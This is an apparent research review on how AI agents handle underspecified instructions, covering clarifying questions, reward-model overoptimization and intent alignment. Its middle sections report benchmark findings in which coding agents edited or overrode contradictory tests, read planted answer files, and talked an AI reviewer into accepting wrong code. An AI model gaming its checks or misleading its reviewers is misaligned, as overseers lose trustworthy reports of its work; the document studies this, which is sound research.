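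They tested the idea by training three small models on factual questions, many of which had several valid answers. One method judged each reply by itself. The other simulated the user's response to a clarifying question, let the model answer, and judged that final answer. If two replies tied, it preferred the one that hadn't needed a question. The second method raised F1, a score that combines how many of the expected answers a model gives with how many of its answers are right, by 4% to 5%. It also made the models 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask.

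The results fit the hypothesis, but the gains are modest and the users were simulated. The results also don't show how much of commercial models' reluctance comes from their preference data.

The *Ambig-SWE* results suggest that some models can ask for missing information but don't by default. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the incomplete issues when told it could ask, but only 9% when told to check that it had all the necessary information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect this is because its training rewarded only finishing the task. Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks may add to the problem, because grading a model on a single attempt rewards a lucky guess but not a good question. If companies train agents on tasks where nobody is there to reply, the agents will also learn to guess instead of asking.

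### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, $r$ the chance that the answer prevents it, and $c$ the cost of the question to the user. The agent should ask when

$$p \times L \times r > c$$

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out now and after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It asks if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, which ignores the stakes. An agent that is 80% sure should probably choose a colour for a chart without asking, but it should ask before deleting a customer's records. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the new method matched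 or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

For the quarterly report, suppose the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong kind of quarter, and a wrong report wastes 60 minutes of the user's time. Asking takes three minutes of the user's attention, and an answer prevents the mistake 90% of the time. Asking then saves $0.2 \times 60 \times 0.9 = 10.8$ minutes on average, which is more than the three it takes, so the agent should ask. With the other figures unchanged, asking saves time overall whenever the chance of being wrong is above about 5.6%.

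If the agent wrongly estimates its chance of error at only 3%, it expects a question to save just 1.6 minutes and doesn't ask, so the user loses 7.8 minutes on average. If the true chance is 2% and the agent estimates 20%, it asks needlessly and wastes about 1.9 minutes. Overconfidence is worse in any single case, but needless questions can add up. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports are unclear, with a 20% chance of error, and the other 90 have a 2% chance. The table applies the error rates from *Ambig-SWE* to these reports.

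| How the agent decides | Minutes saved per 100 reports, compared with never asking |
|---|---|
| Asks about exactly the 10 unclear reports | 78 |
| Like Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 59 |
| Like Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 30 |
| Like Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | −87 |
| Always asks | −95 |

An agent that can't tell clear requests from unclear ones would do better here if it never asked. Dong and colleagues' method still has this problem because its probabilities come from the language model itself.

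The rule also assumes that an answer never makes things worse. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. With the original request, where the agent asked nothing, it succeeded. If an answer has a chance $h$ of spoiling a guess that would have been right, the condition becomes

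$$p\,r\,L - (1-p)\,h\,L > c$$

With $h = 0.1$, the question about quarters is still worth asking, since it takes three minutes and saves six. With $h = 0.2$, it saves only 1.2 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

### Stating an assumption instead

One objection to agents that ask questions is that people delegate work to avoid thinking about it. A client may also be unavailable for days, so *SWE-Clar* puts all the questions at the start. The benchmarks can't measure how much questions bother people, because scripts or language models simulate the users. An agent can ask fewer questions by looking for the answers itself first and remembering what the user has already said.

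The agent can also guess, tell the user what it assumed and continue. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents a system for robots with one tool that asks the user and waits for a reply, and another that informs the user without waiting. A coding agent could write at the top of the quarterly report that it used calendar quarters and explain how to switch.

This works well if the assumption is easy to reverse. Suppose the note takes half a minute to read, the user spots a wrong assumption 80% of the time, and changing it then takes five minutes. The expected cost is

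$$0.5 + 0.2 \times (0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 60) = 3.7 \text{ minutes}$$

Asking would take 4.2 minutes, including time lost to the mistakes it fails to prevent, and guessing silently would take 12. But if the agent has built ten other tables on the same assumption and the change takes 30 minutes, the time lost by stating the assumption rises to 7.7 minutes, so asking is better. A good compromise is to state assumptions early, keep each one in a single place in the code, and save questions for choices that would take a long time to undo.

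Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most wrong guesses can therefore be undone in principle, but only if the user notices them. Someone who doesn't know that the company's fiscal year starts in April may see nothing wrong with "calendar quarters" at the top of the report.

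## Outputs that pass the test and miss the purpose

An agent that never asks what the user wants can still check its work, for example by running tests. But the tests are only a proxy for what the user wants, and the agent may find a way to pass them without doing the job.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose. In one of its examples, a robot arm had to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

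The wedding toast for Taylor also fits its specification and misses the purpose, but it came about differently. A model can misread a request in a single attempt, as this one did when it guessed the most common occasion. Gaming, by contrast, happens when a search for high scores finds outputs that score well but miss the purpose. The robot arm tried many movements, and training reinforced those that scored well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so gaming can get worse as systems improve.

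Generative models come under this kind of pressure in three ways. Developers often train a model to raise its score from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. After training, best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs. A coding agent may also revise its program until the tests pass.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests wrong. It takes 103 short competition problems and 349 bug fixes from real projects, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version changes the expected output to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds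 another that expects 5 for the same input.

The instructions told agents to follow the written task, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore followed the tests instead of the written task, so the ideal pass rate is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems.

Passing the conflicting version is better evidence of gaming than passing the one-off version. An agent can pass a one-off test with ordinary code that returns the wrong answer, perhaps because it took the test as a clarification of the task. But no ordinary function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input, so to pass both conflicting tests, an agent has to edit them or write code that exists only to satisfy them.

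| Pass rate with conflicting tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Bug fixes, looser prompt | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Bug fixes, strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller drop |
| Short problems, loose prompt | 92% | over 85% | not given |
| Short problems, strict prompt | 1% | 33% | not given |

The loose prompts for the short problems didn't explain what to do if the tests and the written task disagreed. Once the prompt covered this, GPT-5 rarely passed, so most of its earlier passes probably came from unclear priorities, which might have confused a human programmer too. Unclear priorities don't explain the bug-fix results, because GPT-5 had the strict prompt there and still passed more than half.

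The set-up may explain some of those passes. The prompt told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the software kept returning failures and prompting them to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, the two OpenAI models usually stopped passing. As with clarifying questions, some models will report a problem if they are given an accepted way to do so.

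Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1 because the Claude models mainly cheated by editing tests. However, agents could still cheat in other ways.

Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate only from 33% to 38% on the conflicting bug fixes, and from 80% to 83% on solvable tasks. Agents could also run code before submitting, so even a single submission could follow considerable trial and error. Training that rewards passing tests may account for much of the remaining pass rate on the conflicting fixes, but the experiment didn't test this.

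Adding language models as a second check on the agents' work helped only partly. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes. In one case, the agent said the wrong behaviour was needed for compatibility with older code, and the reviewer accepted this.

### Newer agents

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent may assume an obviously contradictory test is a mistake and openly fix it, which they don't consider cheating. Their own tasks look feasible, and each has a shortcut that common sense rules out. In one, the agent competes to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Trying to read that file counts as cheating.

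Cheating rates, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Telling the agent "Don't cheat!" or asking for its own work could lower the rate substantially but didn't reliably prevent cheating. The rate also depended on the agent software. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its own company's software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

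These rates depend on the temptations the researchers planted, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *CheatBench* also measures something slightly different from *ImpossibleBench*, because an agent that copies the coordinates does give the right answer. The user wanted the work done honestly, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it was.

The newest models have improved a great deal on software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted how many apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, broke the rules.

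| Model | Tasks | Apparent passes | Passes that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had 32 passes that kept to the rules, compared with 13 for Fable 5, even though its overall pass rate was lower (51% versus 74%). The pass rate alone would make it look worse. Some of Fable 5's other passes might also have succeeded without breaking the rules, so the true improvement could be smaller.

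GPT-6 Astra had no violations here, but it cheated on 90% of *CheatBench*'s photograph and visual-puzzle tasks. Training a model not to game software tests evidently doesn't stop it from cheating on other kinds of tasks.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n selection can favour bad outputs even though no agent takes a shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a simple formula for the strength of the selection to study this effect.

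Rank all the outputs a model might produce by their proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given output. With a single draw, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ draws has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old:

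$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=32$ this is about 2.5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12, selection makes the chosen output roughly 12 times (as a geometric average) as likely as it would be in a single draw. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. The true value is zero if a model writes the same program every time, because choosing among 32 identical copies changes nothing.

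Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they had a large "gold" reward model play the human. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as proxies. As they selected harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score from best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

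where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at 32 outputs, the gain would disappear at 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 outputs. Selection therefore does its damage slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 outputs and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

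This makes gaming an unlikely explanation for the failure of best-of-32 on pictures with ten requirements, since over-optimisation usually produces a gain first.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following a bell curve. Selecting on the score then gains true quality equal to only a fraction of the gain in score:

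$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise makes scores vary as much as real differences in quality do, half the apparent gain is real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But with this kind of noise, harder selection still improves the output. Quality falls only if the noise includes occasional huge errors or the scorer is systematically wrong about unusual outputs.

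### What later work found

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. A developer can therefore look for the best $n$ by comparing the proxy with a more trustworthy judge on a sample of outputs.

The fall also occurs when the true measure is whether an answer is correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school maths problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers per problem. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

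The remedy lowers the score of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones, because the reward model is less reliable on them. With this penalty, choosing among 512 answers gave 81.1% accuracy in maths. On the harder tasks accuracy was 11.0%, but choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%. The reward model evidently lowered accuracy there, and reducing its influence worked better than correcting it.

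More human ratings should make a proxy safer to optimise, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation can't help and may hurt. Their experiments, again with a large model standing in for people, used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%.

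Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found when training against a reward model.

### Image models that learn a scorer's tastes

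Over-optimisation in image models is often visible. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open image model Janus-Pro separately against several scorers. A scorer based on human preferences led to oversaturated colours and less accurate scenes. An object detector led to simple pictures with the requested objects in the middle. With every scorer, the model drew duplicated limbs and warped objects.

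The scorers mostly missed these faults. Hong and colleagues tested the scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible fault. The human-preference scorer scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training against that scorer and the detector together gave steadier results, but the colours remained oversaturated.

Adding a scorer designed to spot such faults raised the realism of models trained on human preferences from 0.45 to 0.58 on a separate benchmark, while their aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Realism was 0.36 before any of this training, so the original training had improved it, even though it also taught the models to exploit the original scorer.

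An image model can also pick up unrequested styles from a critic that describes how to fix a picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for four brown monkeys that produces only three. A vision-language model rewrites the prompt to emphasise the number, but also adds a mossy log and golden sunset light. The image model then learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the rewritten one, which teaches it to add the sunset as well as correct the count.

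To measure this, Li and colleagues told the critic to put a sunset in every rewrite. Before training, 1.4% to 2.7% of the test pictures had one. After training with two existing methods, 82.1% to 99.6% did. Sunsets can also become more common without that instruction. In one run with the ordinary critic, only 4.5% of rewrites mentioned warm light, but 25.9% of the trained model's pictures had a sunset.

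The remedy uses two versions of the critic's rewrite, one with four monkeys and one with three. Both include the log and the sunset. The image model learns only from the difference between them, so the shared scenery cancels out. Sunsets then appeared in 1.2% to 2.4% of pictures, and the models still got better at following prompts.

The saturated colours are a clear case of gaming, because they raised the score. The sunsets mostly aren't, because the image model copied them from the critic whether or not they helped, and with one image model the score fell below its starting point. But the sunsets can still miss what the user wanted. GenEval 2, the benchmark used here, doesn't penalise unrequested lighting, so a picture of four brown monkeys at sunset passes even if the user wanted them at midday.

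### What a verification loop lets through

A verification loop searches for an output that its checker will accept, so the checker's mistakes matter more than they would in a single check. Let $g$ be the chance that an attempt is good, $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a good output, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. Of the outputs that pass, the share that are good is

$$\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)f}$$

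Suppose the checker accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If 35% of attempts are good, 91% of the accepted outputs are good. If only 1% of attempts are good, 15% of the accepted outputs are. On a task the model can't do at all, every accepted output is bad, and a loop with 32 independent attempts has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. *ImpossibleBench* deliberately uses impossible tasks, with agents that can also look for ways to pass.

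The loop is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest requests, where users also need it most. Drawing more attempts makes a false pass more likely, and training the generator against the same checker can raise $f$ itself, because the model learns which bad outputs pass. Using different kinds of checks helps because a bad output has to pass all of them, which is one advantage of EPIC's separate tools for counting, colour and position. It also makes sense to limit the number of attempts and have a person review outputs that took many tries.

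None of this explains much about the wedding toast. With one output and no selection, the best-of-n formula gives a shift of $\log 1 - 0 = 0$. Optimisation during training can still affect a single output, as with the saturated colours and perhaps the missing visa reminders. But calling an error gaming requires some evidence that the score favoured it over the right answer. A rater who had seen only "Write a toast for Taylor" would have no reason to score a wedding toast above an equally good retirement toast. The agents in *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, were given the correct requirement but followed the tests instead.

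## Treating an instruction as evidence of what the user wants

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition helps to separate wrong guesses, such as the wedding toast for Taylor, from cases like *ImpossibleBench*, where agents disregarded their instructions.

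Christiano's definition of alignment concerns motives, so an aligned assistant can still fail. An assistant that buys someone apples because it wrongly believes they prefer apples to oranges is aligned but mistaken under this definition. Learning more about the person would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

### Which failures are failures of trying?

Most failures in the earlier cases look like failures of competence. The image model that left out the laptop had a clear prompt but couldn't carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the mixed-list exercise the same way every time, so nothing suggests it detected a second reading.

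The agent that builds a quarterly report on calendar quarters is harder to classify. If its reasoning never mentions fiscal quarters, it made a mistake. If its reasoning mentions both kinds and it picks one without telling the user, the failure is closer to a failure of intent, because an assistant trying to produce the right report would at least mention the choice. Even then, it may have misjudged whether asking was worth interrupting the user. Christiano thinks an aligned assistant has to make that judgement and can get it wrong.

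The bug-fixing agents in *ImpossibleBench* come closest to a clear failure of intent, since they had instructions to stop if a test was wrong. But outputs alone rarely show whether a failure is one of intent, because an agent that infers the wrong goal can deliver the same file as one that pursues a goal of its own.

It isn't clear that "trying" applies to an image model. Trying to do something normally involves having some idea of the goal and changing course when an action doesn't serve it. When a user asks for a woman writing with a dart and a diffusion model draws her with a pen, no step compares the unfinished picture with an estimate of what the user wanted. Developers do train the model towards a goal, but that doesn't make the goal the model's motive. Christiano makes the same point about people, who evolved under selection for reproduction but don't generally aim to maximise it.

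The word "trying" fits better when the image model is part of a larger system. EPIC compares each picture with a list of requirements and chooses its next action based on which ones the picture failed, so it is reasonable to say it is trying to meet them. It still isn't trying to give the user the watercolour they imagined, because nothing in the system represents that wish. For an image model on its own, it seems more useful to ask how accurately it follows prompts, without attributing motives to it.

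### A stated goal as an observation

To do what someone wants, an assistant has to work out what that is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for robots. A designer gives a robot a reward function, a formula for scoring its behaviour. Planning software usually treats the formula as the definition of the goal. The paper treats it as evidence about the goal from a fallible person who had particular situations in mind.

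In one example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a formula for these goals and tests it on maps without lava. On a map with lava, a robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through the lava.

Let $w$ stand for what Alice really wants, $\tilde{w}$ for the formula she wrote and $\tilde{M}$ for her test maps. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a formula if it produces behaviour she likes on those maps:

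$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ describes the behaviour that the formula produces on the test maps, such as the time taken and the grass crossed, and $\beta$ is a measure of how good a designer Alice is. If $\beta$ is 0, she writes formulas at random and the robot learns nothing from them. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

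$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\, P(w)$$

A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't care about it would be equally happy with this formula on maps without lava, so the formula doesn't indicate how the designer feels about lava. The robot samples possible goals, scores each route under all of them, and picks the route whose worst score is highest, which takes it around the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the formula literally, even when the designer had given it no category for lava.

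What an omission means depends on the situations the user had in mind when writing the instruction. In the DALL-E copying experiment, omissions were informative because participants were looking at the target. A developer who wrote a trip adviser's instructions with only domestic holidays in mind would leave out visas, but that omission doesn't show what the developer wants for a trip to China. A rule such as "add nothing the user didn't ask for" therefore suits the copying task but not the trip adviser.

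### A worked example

People interpret each other in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

Suppose that 80% of the people who ask for a toast without naming the occasion want one for a wedding and 20% want one for a retirement. A wedding toast usually honours two people, so suppose that only 30% of the wedding speakers would name just one person, compared with 90% of the retirement speakers. "Write a toast for Taylor" names one person, so

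$$P(\text{wedding} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.24}{0.42} \approx 0.57$$

and the chance of a retirement is about 0.43. A wedding is still the best single guess, so a system that always writes for the likeliest reading produces the same toast as before. But its chance of being wrong has risen from 20% to 43%, which makes a question more worthwhile under the rule for asking.

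The new probabilities can also change which output is best. Suppose the right toast is worth 10 points to the user, a toast for the wrong occasion is worth nothing, and a toast about Taylor's character that mentions no occasion is worth 6. With an 80% chance of a wedding, the wedding toast is worth 8 points on average and is the better choice. With a 57% chance, it is worth only 5.7 on average, so the toast that mentions no occasion is better.

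The robot's worst-case rule would choose the neutral toast even if 99% of such users wanted a wedding toast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot is overcautious in this way and would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also can't recover a goal that isn't among the possibilities it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

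### Learning from what the user does next

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a setting in which such exchanges pay off, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Both want to maximise the expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad \text{with } r_t = R(s_t, h_t, m_t; \theta)$$

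Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $h_t$ is the person's action and $m_t$ is the assistant's. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Both receive more reward if the assistant learns $\theta$, so the assistant has a reason to ask about it and the person has a reason to reveal it, without a separate reward for asking or explaining.

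For years, researchers solved only tiny versions of this game, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to building houses in the video game Minecraft, which has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. A correct change to a block gives both players a point, and an incorrect one takes one away.

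A simulated player working alone used 200 building actions and completed 70.8% of the house. With the assistant, the player used 158 actions and the pair completed 79.8%. PPO, a standard training method, produced assistants that helped very little. Early in training, most guesses about an unknown house are wrong, so these assistants learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* avoids this by using a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and a separate search procedure to plan from those predictions. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

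The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

A single-shot generator plays a version of this game that ends after its first move. It can infer something about what the user wants from their words, but not from later actions such as breaking a block.

### Implied terms

Lawyers have dealt with incomplete instructions for much longer than programmers have. If a contract specifies only the delivery of 100 pounds of peas for $200, neither party expects delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. People can't think of every situation, covering them all would take too much work, and some things are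 hard to describe or verify. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, like a user who plans to revise a prompt after seeing the first draft.

Contracts leave things out, but they still work because courts and customs fill the gaps. If a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room and a vase is in the way, they walk around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but it has an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

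Current language models are better placed than that robot because their training text contains a great deal about what people expect of each other, but general knowledge doesn't settle every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield first change the example so that the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase. They then make the vase sacred to those patients. The right implied term depends on local facts, so the assistant has to know how to find them.

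Developers now write some of these implied terms themselves. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow explicit instructions and reasonably address what the user implies, without overstepping. The models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and in a conversation they should usually proceed with the task and state what they assumed.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may welcome several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution also distinguishes the immediate request from the goal behind it. A user who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out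 other bugs but not necessarily fix them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches are similar. OpenAI puts more weight on whose instructions have authority and tells its models not to adopt goals beyond those instructions, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement about what the person wants. The *ImpossibleBench* agents should have reported the faulty tests under either approach.

### What happens to the things a wish leaves out

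Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified result occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building specifies that his mother should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note added in 2024, he explains that the essay is about how complex human values are, and that he never meant it to show that an AI couldn't understand them.

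*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so a robot can't increase all the attributes indefinitely. The person can include only $J < L$ attributes in the robot's goal, and the robot maximizes that goal.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes.

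That final state isn't necessarily terrible. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the limit on resources. The set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact for every $u$, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes they chose to include.

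Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. Utility is then 16. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

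The theorem assumes a robot that optimises without limit and has no information about the omitted attributes. But if a user asks for a toast and doesn't mention humour, a single-shot language model writes one with about as much humour as such toasts usually have, rather than minimising humour to make room for something else. The theorem is more relevant to training and to long searches against a score, and the oversaturated colours produced by image models trained on human preferences look like a mild case of the same problem.

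Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can leave every attribute the goal omits unchanged, which is roughly what a user wants when asking an editing model to add a cup and change nothing else. Or the person can update the goal at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. If the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too far between updates, every step is an improvement. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, provided each goal includes the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, so that the robot can trade one for the other.

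The second remedy requires less of the user than writing a complete prompt, since they only have to know what they would most like to improve next. But the proof assumes that the robot drops the old goal when it gets a new one. In the experiments with split and changing requests, language models often failed to drop it.

### A benchmark for the outcome behind an instruction

An online checkout keeps timing out, and the shop's owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually already been charged and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge many customers twice.

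*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce "outcome alignment". An agent is outcome-aligned if it delivers what the task really requires while the instruction is still incomplete. This is stricter than intent alignment, because an agent that tries hard and fails doesn't count.

The TiGanEval benchmark contains 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. AI agents built the tasks, and human experts reviewed and repaired them. The first instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. The agent attempting a task can discover the missing requirements from the code, the records or its own experiments.

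The agent can also question the owner, played by a language model. This owner doesn't know the missing requirements, whereas the user in *Ambig-SWE* had the full bug report. The agent gets four attempts. If a delivery fails, the owner describes a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent can try again.

The researchers tested 12 models, eight of which they call frontier models. In the "literal" condition, they prompted agents to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification. In the "evidence" condition, they told agents that the owner's messages were evidence about the project and that the owner might be wrong about causes. In the "full" condition, agents got the evidence prompt and an instruction containing all five requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent met all five requirements.

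| Model | Literal, first attempt | Evidence, first attempt | Evidence, by fourth attempt | Full, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| Average of all eight | 6.6 | 15.4 | 42.6 | 74.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that outcome alignment is "broadly missing". The success rates overstate the problem, because a task counts as a success only if all five requirements are met. On average, the eight models met 57% of individual requirements on the first attempt in the evidence condition, compared with 92% in the full condition. The first instruction covered an average of only 0.72 requirements per task. Even if the models met all of those, they must also have met about half of the requirements they hadn't been told about.

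The literal condition doesn't represent ordinary use either, because its prompt forbade agents to infer further requirements from the project, and few users would write that. Nobody tested what agents do with the instruction alone, so telling a real agent to treat requests as evidence could help much less than the table suggests. The test also left out Claude models and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

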